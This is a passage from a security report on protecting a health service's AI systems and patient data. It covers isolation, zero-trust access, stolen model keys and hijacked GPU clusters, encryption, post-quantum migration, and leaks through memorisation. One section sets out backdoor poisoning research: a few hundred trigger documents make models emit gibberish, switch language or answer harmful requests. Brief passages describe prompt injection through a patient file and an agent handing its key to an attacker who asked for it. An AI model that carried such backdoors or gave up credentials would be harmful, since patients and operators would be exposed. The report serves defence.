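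An assistant has to receive questions and return answers, so it needs a link in each direction. Two separate one-way links are still harder to abuse than one ordinary connection, because a simple program at each crossing can refuse everything except short text in a fixed format. A proof can show that such a program follows its specification, but if the specification allows patient data in an answer, the program will also let the wrong patient's data through.

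RAND concludes that operators can build such a centre today with proven technology. This is more optimistic than the SL5 draft, which found that current AI chips fall short. The difference may be partly because a centre with fixed software and no training needs to support much less. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps, so evidence from daily use will take some time.

RAND acknowledges the design's drawbacks, which are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they would not suit general use. An emergency service that needs a dependable model for a few well-defined tasks could probably work within these limits, but it would be much harder to run a hospital assistant that has to search new test results all day.

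### What isolation costs

Isolating a network delays security updates. If staff carry updates in on a disk once a week, each one arrives three and a half days late on average. The delay is less dangerous than on an open network, because fewer attackers can reach an unpatched flaw, but an intruder already inside benefits from every extra day. If engineers have proved properties of the software, they also have to repeat some of those proofs whenever they change a component, which adds to the delay.

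The SL5 limits would make training across several sites very difficult. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together almost in real time. They warn that such links expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept the traffic. The limits would largely remove that risk, but also most of the benefit of linking sites.

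In the simplest method, the sites exchange a correction for every weight. For a model the size of the health service's, that is another terabyte, which would take 93 days to cross the capped link. If training needed 10,000 exchanges and a courier carried the disks once a day, the exchanges would take 27 years. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by disk as a speculative option for one type of training and acknowledge that their rules may make distributed training infeasible. A national laboratory that cannot get enough electricity at one site would have to choose between a smaller model and a weaker enclave. The health service avoids this problem because it trains only at its main site.

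Staff may also bypass the rules. If an approved transfer takes two days, somebody will eventually use a memory stick. At 100 megabytes a second, it can copy the patient database in ten minutes, 800 times faster than the capped link. Samsung's engineers meant no harm when they pasted source code into a public chatbot. Blocking the ports on every machine helps, but a clinician can still photograph a screen.

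Because of these drawbacks, the health service isolates its network partly rather than completely, as Viggh and Tsagaratos recommend doing. Its computing, storage and management zones have no route to the internet, and hospitals can reach the gateway only over private lines. The service keeps the outbound limit of 1 megabit a second because stealing the whole database would then take days instead of seconds, though the limit does little to protect single records.

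To discourage workarounds, the health service also requires its security team to give staff a decision within two hours on 95% of requests to move a file. The team publishes the figure every month. If it misses the target two months in a row, the director must add people or simplify the procedure.

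## Controlling access by staff, software and AI agents

The network's rules determine which machines can connect, but they cannot distinguish a clinician from a thief who has her password. The health service therefore also has to check which person or program is requesting data, and which data, every time.

### Zero trust in five steps

Guo and Tomlinson describe zero trust as a framework that assumes breaches are inevitable and trusts nobody merely for being inside the network. In practice, software repeats five steps for every request:

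1. Identify the person or program.
2. Check the device.
3. Check the purpose.
4. Grant the narrowest right that will do the job, for the shortest time.
5. Record the request and the decision.

| Step | Clinician | Database administrator | Training job | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Her security key and PIN | A separate administrator account with its own security key | A certificate that the scheduler issues when the job starts | Its own identity, plus that of the clinician it works for |
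| Device | A hospital computer with current updates | The one management workstation | A server whose built-in software matches the approved copy | A server running the approved version of the agent |
| Purpose | The patient is on her ward or appointment list | An open repair request | A project that a named official approved | The question the clinician has just asked |
| Right | Read and add to this record until her shift ends | Change database settings for two hours, without reading records | Read one training set and save checkpoints until the job ends | Read this patient's record for five minutes |
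| Record | Which record she opened, and when | A replayable recording of the session | Every file read or written | Every query, with both identities |

The purpose of a request is the hardest thing to check automatically, because ward lists are sometimes out of date. A doctor treating an unconscious patient who has just arrived cannot wait for somebody to correct the list, so she can open the record by typing a reason. A reviewer reads the reason the next day, because otherwise anyone could avoid the purpose check by typing a few words. If one request in 5,000 needs this override, reviewers will see 200 a day, which is ten hours of work at three minutes each.

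The health service also has to decide who gets access when the checking software breaks down. It blocks all administrators and programs, but uses a simpler backup system to let clinicians open the records of patients already on their ward.

The program that grants access rights needs at least as much protection as the management network, because an intruder who controls it can grant himself any right. Guo and Tomlinson write that zero trust prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the model, but this does not hold if that component is the program that grants the rights.

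### Signing in

Phishing usually means luring someone to a fake login page. A six-digit code from a phone gives limited protection, since the fake page can pass the code to the real site before it expires. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, describes a hacking campaign against it in May, possibly aimed at gaining access to frontier models. The hackers tried to phish its staff and used AI agents heavily to look for weaknesses.

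A security key, which can be a small plug-in device or part of a phone, resists phishing. When a clinician registers, the device creates a secret that works only for the health service's web address. She never sees the secret, so she cannot give it away. At each login, the site sends a random number, the browser adds the address it is connected to, and the device signs both with the secret. A fake page has a different address, so the device has no secret to sign with.

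Replacing lost devices creates a security risk. If 2% of the 20,000 clinicians lose one each year, the help desk will issue 400 replacements, and a thief who convincingly poses as a clinician may get one too. The health service therefore gives everyone a spare and replaces devices only in person.

An attacker can also steal a token, the temporary pass a site gives a browser or program after login so that it doesn't have to log in again. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* describes attackers using stolen tokens to get around multi-factor checks. Tokens should therefore expire quickly, and the most serious actions should require the security key again.

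Administrators need an ordinary account for email and attachments, and a privileged account that they use only on the management workstation. If they open a malicious attachment, it runs with only the rights of an ordinary employee.

Old permissions accumulate as people change jobs. Suppose 3,000 clinicians a year leave or move to another ward. If removing their old permissions takes 30 days, then at any moment about 250 people have permissions they should not have. If it takes one day, only about eight do. The health service therefore connects its accounts to the payroll system, where departures are recorded first. The rule that deletes permissions after 90 days without use removes some of those that remain, but a thief who uses an old permission prevents its deletion, so managers also review their staff's permissions twice a year.

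### Short-lived credentials for software

A program cannot press a button on a security key, so it usually proves its identity with an API key, a long password stored in a file. These keys often work until someone remembers to cancel them. The LiteLLM attacker used a key that an employee had accidentally published 136 days earlier.

A training job at the health service has no stored key. When the job starts, it requests access from a credential server, which checks with the scheduler that the job should be running on that machine. The server then issues a credential that opens one training set for 15 minutes. The job renews the credential until it finishes.

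A thief can still use a stolen credential before it expires after fifteen minutes. Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen criminals use exposed credentials within minutes. The health service's credentials therefore work only from its own machines. An intruder who controls one of those machines can keep renewing its credentials, so each credential should give access to as little as possible.

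### Why an agent needs its own identity

If an AI agent logs in as a doctor, it can do everything the doctor can, including opening 200 patients' records, prescribing drugs and sending letters. To summarise one patient's history, it only needs to read that patient's record. The agent should be allowed to take an action only if the doctor may take it, this type of agent may ever take it, and the task requires it. A prompt injection hidden in the patient's file could then expose no more than that patient's record.

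A separate identity for the agent also lets investigators see from the log whether the doctor or the agent made a query, and lets staff switch off a faulty version of the agent without locking out any doctors. Every record the agent opens should still count towards the doctor's limit of 200, and if the agent passes work to a second agent, it can pass on only rights it already has. An agent that runs overnight without a user needs a named employee who is responsible for it.

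An agent should never see the keys it uses. A gateway can add the key after a request leaves the agent, so the agent cannot reveal it. In March 2026 an attacker obtained a key from one of METR's agents by asking for it.

### Stolen access to models

A METR researcher had put the agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. The application, which an AI had largely written, contained a flaw that silently switched off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker used the stolen key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of model usage. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR found no sign that the attacker had obtained anything besides the key.

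METR missed the theft partly because it often runs very large tests, which produce many spurious error messages. The model's developer had also given METR free usage, so there was no bill to notice and no way to set a spending limit on the key. A national research centre could easily have the same problem, because its users do not pay for computing time and heavy use is normal.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, calls this practice LLMjacking and dates it to May 2024. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) puts victims' fraudulent bills at hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports charges that sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports totals of up to $1 million. These figures come from firms that investigate serious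 incidents, so a typical theft probably costs much less.

Much of the stolen access goes to resellers. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", services that forward their customers' requests through a pool of accounts, many of them stolen, and charge a fraction of the official price. Many AI providers set no limit on use and bill customers later. A thief with a developer's account can also create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts. Unit 42 says victims have little chance of recovering the money.

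Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that a suspected China-linked espionage group ran AI models inside cloud systems it had already breached. This gave the group free computing power and less outside monitoring. It has targeted medical and military research organisations in North America.

The health service pays a foreign cloud provider to answer questions about published guidelines. Suppose this normally costs $3,000 a day. A thief spending at METR's rate would multiply the bill by about ten, so an alert set at twice the usual hourly cost would reveal the theft on the first day. A hard limit of $6,000 a day would cap the loss.

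The hard limit also gives attackers a way to cut off the service. Business Standard (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike has found attackers deliberately running up victims' AI bills to hurt them, a tactic it calls cost harvesting. Someone who wanted to disrupt the health service could use a stolen key to spend the day's $6,000 early in the morning, leaving every hospital without the guideline page. Giving each hospital its own key and limit would confine the disruption from a stolen key to that hospital.

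### Hijacked computing capacity

A job scheduler decides which machines in a cluster run which work. Anyone who can submit jobs to it can use the whole cluster. Intruders often use stolen capacity to mine cryptocurrency, which turns computing power and electricity directly into money.

In November 2025 the security company Oligo described a cryptocurrency-mining campaign against clusters that run Ray, a free program for distributing AI work across many machines. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand in their earlier research. Some were decoys set up by researchers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or hijacked. The attackers reached clusters with thousands of machines, worth about $4 million a year. Renting the machines in one of these clusters would cost more than $3 million a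 year.

Ray's developers dispute that the weakness is a flaw. They designed Ray to run whatever code it receives and tell users to keep it inside a strictly controlled network. Lumelsky and Elbaz reply that many users ignore this warning and that, without an official fix, they have no safe version to install. Either way, a government buyer's scheduler should be unreachable from the internet. It should also refuse any job without a valid identity, because an intruder may already be inside the network.

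The miners hid their use of the GPUs, so Ray's display showed busy GPUs as idle. Electricity use is harder to hide. At full load, each of the health service's GPUs draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling. If 30 supposedly idle GPUs are mining at night, consumption will be tens of kilowatts higher than the listed jobs would require. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, six months of this mining for twelve hours a night would cost about $130,000.

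In May 2020, ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, and several research centres in Germany and Switzerland shut users out after intrusions. Attackers had used researchers' stolen login credentials to move from centre to centre, which worked because many researchers have accounts at several. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, linked one group of intrusions that spring to cryptocurrency mining but could not establish the purpose of another. ARCHER had to replace every user's password and login key.

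Auditors can test most of the health service's rules on credentials and capacity in a day or two:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Software credentials expire after 15 minutes | The auditor copies one and tries it 20 minutes later |
| Departing employees lose access the same day | The auditor compares the last 50 departures with the account log |
| An agent can open only the record its task requires | A tester asks it for a second patient's record |
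| The scheduler refuses jobs without an identity | A tester submits one from inside the computing zone |
| Staff notice unexplained use of GPUs within an hour | A tester runs an unlisted job on 16 GPUs at night |
| Keys to the foreign cloud work only from the health service's machines | A tester tries one from outside |

### Vetting staff and requiring two approvals

None of these checks stops employees from misusing access rights they legitimately hold. Under the five-level vetting scheme in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and investigators also interview candidates for the top two levels, as well as those candidates' references. Employers repeat the vetting every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

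Rechecking 20,000 clinicians every 18 months would mean about 13,300 investigations a year. The health service therefore saves the deeper checks for the people who could take everything at once:

| Group | People | Checks before access | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 20,000 | Identity, qualifications and criminal record | Every five years |
| Administrators and engineers | 60 | The same, plus finances and references | Every 18 months |
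| Custodians, who can approve copies of the weights or the whole database | 10 | The same, plus interviews and a government clearance | Every 13 months |

The two smaller groups need about 49 repeat investigations a year, which an investigator who can clear 50 people could just manage.

Two custodians must approve any copy of the weights and any export of more than 200 patients' records. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this by splitting the encryption key. One custodian receives a random number, and the other receives the number that adds to it to give the key, with the sum wrapping round as hours do on a clock. Neither custodian can learn anything about the key from one number alone. Only protected hardware should combine the numbers, because otherwise the first approved copy would leave the complete key on somebody's computer.

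If one custodian in 100 would take a bribe, the chance that two chosen at random would both take one is about 1 in 10,000. This estimate doesn't hold if a corrupt custodian can choose a friend as his partner, so the software should choose the partner. It also doesn't hold if one person controls both accounts, as the LiteLLM attacker did when he approved his own release. Each custodian therefore approves from a separate device, after seeing how many records will leave, where they are going and why.

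The health service requires two people to copy or export data. Anyone on duty can disconnect a system alone, because waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency.

### Monitoring staff lawfully

According to the NIST catalogue, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, conflicts with coworkers and persistent disgruntlement often come before some insider crimes. The catalogue suggests using personnel records to focus monitoring, but it warns that this raises serious privacy concerns and says lawyers should be involved.

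The law can limit such monitoring considerably. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. The Romanian courts had failed to establish whether the employer had warned him in advance about the monitoring and its extent. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. The health service tells staff what it records, monitors access to patient data and model weights, and does not monitor private messages.

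Even lawful monitoring produces many false suspicions. Suppose two of the 20,000 clinicians are stealing records, and the software catches both but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag about 202 people, 200 of them innocent. An alert should therefore lead to a question about a particular record, never directly to punishment. Analysts first see a code instead of the employee's name, and they can reveal the name only if a lawyer outside the security team agrees.

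### Whether private employers can vet well enough

A company can check court records and call former employers, but it cannot search intelligence files. Lying on the US government's clearance form is a crime, whereas an applicant who lies to an employer may lose only the job. Thiergart and colleagues add conditions that become stricter with each level, such as reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel and accepting restrictions after leaving the job. A patient foreign intelligence agency could still recruit someone who complies with all of them.

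State vetting fails too. Jack Teixeira, who posted secret US military documents online in 2022 and 2023, had a top-secret clearance. A clearance makes a bad appointment less likely, but it cannot replace controls on what one person can do. Thiergart and colleagues similarly argue that two-person approval is particularly important because private vetting is weak.

The health service can obtain state clearances for its ten custodians but not for the foreign cloud company's staff, so nobody at that company holds any part of a key to patient data. A private operator that cannot obtain state clearances should assume that one of its custodians secretly works for someone else. It can test whether its controls would stop such a custodian by giving a tester one custodian's account, device and building pass for a week and asking the tester to copy the model weights.

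## Protecting databases and training data from theft and tampering

Encryption can stop an intruder who gets past the network and access checks from reading the data, but detecting tampering requires other measures.

### One blood test from collection to deletion

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain published ten practices for protecting AI data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers both the data that trains a system and the data it uses in daily work. The health service applies the practices to a patient's blood test like this:

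| Stage | What the health service does | Mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Accepts results only from registered laboratories, and records which machine produced each one | Tampering |
| Arrival | Compares the result's fingerprint with the one the laboratory sent | Tampering |
| Correction | Adds a new entry, signed by whoever made the correction, and keeps the old one | Tampering |
| Labelling | Marks the result as restricted, along with any answer the assistant bases on it | Leaks |
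| Storage and transfer | Encrypts it on disk and on every line | Leaks |
| Training | Replaces the patient's name, number and birth date with invented ones | Leaks |
| Deletion | Destroys the key to the record, and erases disks before anyone reuses them | Leaks |
| Yearly review | Looks for new copies and new threats | Both |

Measures against leaks do little to prevent tampering. Someone who cannot read an encrypted file may still be able to delete it or replace it with last month's copy. Signing a file to detect tampering does not stop anyone from reading it.

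Replacing personal details, which NSA calls data masking, works better on database columns than on letters, where a name can appear anywhere. If the masking program misses a name in one of every 200 letters, names will remain in 10,000 of the 2 million training letters. Even a perfectly masked letter can identify the only person in a small town with a rare disease. The health service therefore masks the letters and still protects them at SL4.

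### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encryption at rest scrambles data stored on a disk. It protects the health service's data if somebody steals or discards a disk, or copies a backup. The usual method, AES-256, encrypts and decrypts data with the same 256-bit key. Encryption in transit protects data as it travels between computers. The two computers agree on a temporary key, then use it to encrypt everything they send, usually under a protocol called TLS.

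Neither kind of encryption stops an intruder with a valid account. The database has to decrypt a record before a clinician can read it, and it will also decrypt the record for a thief who has logged in as her. If one key decrypts the whole database, a thief with an administrator's account may get all 30 million records in readable form.

The health service limits this by giving each patient's record its own key. The keys take up only 960 megabytes, at 32 bytes each. They are stored on a separate key server, which is encrypted under a master key that never leaves a tamper-resistant device. When a clinician opens a record, the key server checks her access rights and how many patients' records she has opened that day before it unlocks the key. It enforces the daily limit of 200 patients itself, so the limit also applies to a program that bypasses the assistant. An administrator who copies the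 60-gigabyte database file can't read the records in it.

Storing a database's encryption keys on a separate server protects the data only if different people run the two systems. Database administrators have no account on the key server, and the key server's administrators cannot copy the database. The master key needs a spare, because losing the only copy would make every record permanently unreadable. Two custodians each keep half of the spare, in safes at separate sites.

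Separate keys also make deletion easier. Destroying one patient's key makes every encrypted copy of that patient's record unreadable, including copies in old backups. For whole disks, the NSA recommends destroying the key, erasing the memory blocks or overwriting the data.

The search index is the weak point because all of it has to be in readable form. The software finds the letters closest in meaning to a question by comparing the question with every letter. An intruder who controls the machine while it is running can therefore bypass the patients' keys, so the index runs on machines that do nothing else. Destroying a deleted patient's key doesn't remove their entries from the index, and staff have to do that separately. It also doesn't remove the record from a model that has already memorised it.

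### Databases left open

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz checked what DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had exposed to the internet. DeepSeek's app was then the most popular in Apple's App Store (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*). Wiz found about 30 internet addresses belonging to the company, most of them harmless. The researchers then looked beyond the two ports, or numbered connection points, that websites normally use. Ports 8123 and 9000 led to a database that required no password.

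The database held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone could run commands through a web page and take full control of the database, so a visitor could probably have altered the data as well as read it. Wiz looked only at the list of tables and their contents, and DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. It is not known whether anyone else had found it first.

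Encrypting the disks would not have helped, because the database itself was answering the queries. A routine port scan from outside the network would have caught the mistake. If the health service has 20 public addresses, a program that tries 1,000 ports a second can test all 65,535 ports on all 20 addresses in about 22 minutes. The health service runs this scan every night and treats any open port that is not on its approved list as an incident.

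An outside scan misses databases that are wrongly exposed only to logged-in users. The US Department of Homeland Security had this problem in 2023, according to an internal memo that came to light in 2025. For about two months, a wrong setting let everyone on its information-sharing network, including private-sector users and some foreign nationals, read sensitive intelligence reports in a section meant for a limited group. The platform was not an AI system, but an AI assistant searching it would have followed the same wrong setting.

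To check for this mistake, the health service puts an invented patient in every database, index, log and backup. Each night a program signs in with an account that has no right to patient data and tries to open the invented patient's record. If it succeeds anywhere, any clinician, contractor or researcher with a login could do the same.

### Why short keys have to go

Two computers using AES-256 must share a key, so they need a safe way to agree on one. Most have long done this with public-key methods such as RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it.

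A small example shows how RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring. The owner picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power of 3 and gets 8. The owner raises 8 to the power of a private number, 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is the original 2. Anyone who knows that 55 is 5 times 11 can easily calculate the private number. Real keys use products hundreds of digits long and are safe only as long as nobody can factor them.

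On 19 September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude to factor a 270-digit (896-bit) RSA number, and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The number was a public challenge, so factoring it exposed nobody's data. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The health service's own 300 GPUs could have done the same work in about five weeks. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work used idle GPUs and set the second factoring record in 16 days.

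Some older equipment still uses 1,024-bit keys. The standard formula for factoring difficulty suggests that these are about 30 times harder to break and would take roughly 900 GPU-years. That would cost about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and a centre with India's 38,231 GPUs would need about nine days. The true cost is probably lower. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents have since found cheaper ways to factor such keys and to forge signatures made with them. A state agency could already afford the attack, and breaking one key may expose years of traffic.

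By the same formula, today's common 2,048-bit keys are tens of billions of times harder to break than the September record, and both Ivezic and Kovacs described them as safe. But that estimate holds only if nobody finds a better method. That assumption became much weaker on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

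The companies did not name the cryptographic methods affected. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that the NSA did not name them either when it told operators of national security systems on 2 December to speed up their move to new methods. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common public-key family, is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

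*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US officials also said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't easily judge the danger while the details are secret. The best clue is probably what the companies are doing about their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own replacement work forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and disruptive.

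The move to quantum-resistant encryption for patient data cannot wait until every detail is settled. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that foreign states are already collecting encrypted communications to read later. If a diagnosis should stay private for 50 years and the health service takes three years to replace its encryption, the old methods would have to withstand attack for 53 years. Replacing them later would not protect traffic already recorded.

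### Choosing the replacement

The replacements are called post-quantum methods because they were originally designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI say the newly found weaknesses do not affect NIST's standards.

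In November Anthropic shared a faster quantum attack on some lattice problems, which raised concern about the new methods. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) linked this research to the NSA's warning, but Anthropic and OpenAI said three days later that the two were unrelated. A group of cryptographers examined the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that against ML-KEM and ML-DSA as they stand, it needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach.

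The result still matters because it shows that the security of these methods would grow more slowly with size than experts had believed, and because others may improve the attack. CIRG still recommends continuing the move, since a much smaller quantum computer would break the old methods. It advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support, to combine methods based on different mathematics, and to design systems so that staff can replace any one method quickly.

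Dates are already fixed for American buyers. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, and the deadline for federal agencies to finish the change has moved from 2035 to 2030, Otto reports. The health service is not bound by either date, but it copies the approach and works in this order:

1. Staff list every place that uses RSA or elliptic curves, including built-in software and certificates.
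2. They replace the encryption on the lines to hospitals and to the foreign backup, since those are the easiest to record.
3. They replace the keys that sign software, models and records. Somebody who breaks a signing key can pass off a false file as genuine.
4. They retire machines that accept only short keys, or put them behind a gateway that adds modern encryption. An old scanner may never receive an update.
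5. Every new contract requires the supplier to be able to change the encryption method through a software update.

Most data encrypted with AES-256 does not need to be re-encrypted, because NSA considers AES-256 resistant to quantum computers. The exception is data whose AES key was itself encrypted with RSA, which is common for files sent between organisations. A thief who copied both the encrypted file and the encrypted key could use a powerful enough quantum computer to break the RSA encryption, recover the AES key and decrypt the file.

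### What a signature proves

Staff can detect changes to a file by recalculating its hash and comparing it with the stored one. Altering a single digit in a blood test result produces a completely different hash. An attacker who can replace both the file and its stored hash will escape this check. A digital signature prevents that, because the attacker would need the secret signing key to make a matching one.

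If 200,000 medical records change every day, a fingerprint of the whole database will never match yesterday's. The health service therefore keeps one fingerprint per record and a ledger of signed changes. Each ledger entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. Each night a program checks that every changed record has a matching signed change. If an intruder edited an allergy directly in the database, the program would find no signed change for that record.

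The NSA recommends a similar check before training. If the training database's signature fails verification, engineers should abort the run and look for the change before they continue. Guo and Tomlinson also call for a custody record that tracks each document from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights.

Matching fingerprints and signatures don't show that the data was true in the first place. Suppose a laboratory technician swaps the labels on two tubes of blood. The machine measures each sample correctly, signs the results and sends them to the wrong patients' records. Every fingerprint and signature will match, so checking them will never reveal the error.

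A stored fingerprint of a file can reveal later changes, but not false content that was already there when the fingerprint was made. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an address whose owner has let it lapse, then put something else there. NSA reports that this can cost as little as $60 for one collection, and roughly $1,000 in many cases. A fingerprint stored with the list when its makers first checked each picture reveals the swap. It does not reveal false text that an attacker adds to Wikipedia shortly before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, because the fingerprint is made from the altered copy. One analysis that NSA cites estimated that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

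Finding false data requires comparing it with something outside the file. The health service flags a blood group that differs from the patient's earlier records, because blood groups almost never change. Two pharmacists check every new dose in a published guideline against the issuing body's copy before signing it. A single wrong guideline can make the assistant repeat a wrong dose, even if it was never trained on that guideline.

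### How few documents can poison a model

A backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger phrase appears, is the hardest kind of data poisoning to find. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical number of documents for a large model.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and gave larger models more text, as is normal practice. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained each combination three times.

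Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, then the trigger, then a few hundred randomly chosen word fragments. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

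Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further experiments. In one, they continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they gave finished models a further round of training so that a trigger made them answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples in that round from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

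Five months earlier, NSA had suggested adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but the experiments suggest that mixing in more clean data gives little protection. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did slowly weaken the backdoor in the language-switching experiment, but the speed varied in ways that Souly and colleagues could not explain.

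The experiment differs from a real attack in important ways. The largest model had 13 billion weights, while the health service's has about 500 billion. The backdoors triggered simple behaviours, such as gibberish or a change of language, and one that recommends a particular company's drug to certain patients might need more documents. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the later rounds that turn a model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies found conflicting results. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get them past whoever collects the data.

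The SL5 draft acknowledges that later work has not produced a dependable defence. Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July that incidents involving malicious models on public sharing sites had increased significantly. Some of those models contain hostile code, which is a different problem from poisoned training data and easier to find.

### Keeping poison out of the hospital letters

The health service trains its model further on 2 million letters, so 250 poisoned ones would be one in 8,000. An attack using such letters might need more or fewer than in the experiment, but 250 is a reasonable figure to plan for. A single clinic could send that many in a year by adding one each working day.

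Reading a sample is a poor way to find poisoned letters. Staff who read 1,000 letters chosen at random would have about a 12% chance of seeing one. They would have to read almost 24,000 for a 95% chance, which would take about 400 hours at a minute each. They might also fail to recognise a poisoned letter, since a careful attacker would write something that looks like a genuine medical letter.

Monitoring the finished model has a similar weakness. NSA advises operators to suspect an attack when a model's performance changes abruptly, and ordinary ageing of the data when it changes slowly, but a backdoor doesn't affect performance until someone uses its trigger. The guidance also suggests querying several models and taking the majority answer, which helps only if the models were trained on different data.

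It is more promising to look at where the letters come from. For text from the open web, NSA recommends trusting a claim only when it appears on many independent sites, and the health service adapts this to its own authors:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Every training letter has a signed origin record that names its author and clinic | The auditor picks 50 letters at random and traces each one |
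| No letter from an outside clinic enters the training set without review | A tester submits one from an invented clinic |
| A program flags any unusual phrase that appears in 20 or more letters from fewer than five authors | A tester plants a phrase in 20 letters under two names |
| Two engineers approve the final list of letters, and the training program accepts no others | The tester adds one letter after approval, and training must stop |
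| Staff can list every model that learned from a given author within one hour | The auditor names an author |

The phrase search works because a model learns a trigger through repetition, which a program can detect. An attacker could evade the search by using a common phrase, but clinicians would then set off the backdoor by accident and probably report it. The search would also miss a trigger that depends on meaning, such as any question about a certain disease.

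The last requirement, origin records, helps staff respond when a clinic discovers that somebody has been using its account for months. They can find the letters sent from that account and the models trained on those letters, withdraw the models, and retrain from the last version not trained on them. Without origin records, staff would have to distrust all 2 million letters.

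## Keeping models from disclosing the records they learned or retrieved

A letter encrypted in storage can still leak if the model reproduces it or the retrieval software sends it to the wrong clinician.

### How a model memorises

Most of what a model learns in training is general, such as that "breath" often follows "shortness of". Sometimes it also learns to continue a particular letter in the training data almost word for word, which is called memorisation. Extraction means recovering memorised text, usually by giving the model the start of a document and letting it continue.

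A membership test checks only whether a particular document was in the training data, but that alone can be harmful. If a model was trained only on the records of HIV patients, proving that it was trained on someone's record reveals their diagnosis.

Both kinds of test can count general knowledge as memorisation. If a prompt mentions insulin and the model adds "diabetes", it has probably not memorised anything. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends a matched comparison, which repeats the test on similar text that was not in the training data. Only the difference between the two results is evidence of memorisation.

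### Two experiments

Li, Qian and colleagues (*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 10,000 inpatient records from a Yale hospital system. They left the identifiers in the records to measure what the model disclosed. They gave the model the start of a record and checked whether its continuation contained 30 consecutive word fragments from the real text.

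With a 50-fragment prompt, this happened in 2.29% of cases. With 500 fragments, it happened in 28.17%. The model had already scored 7.24% before training on the records, so the training accounted for about 21 percentage points. Across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 901 names. Some of the names may belong to doctors, since the paper's example is a signature on a scan report.

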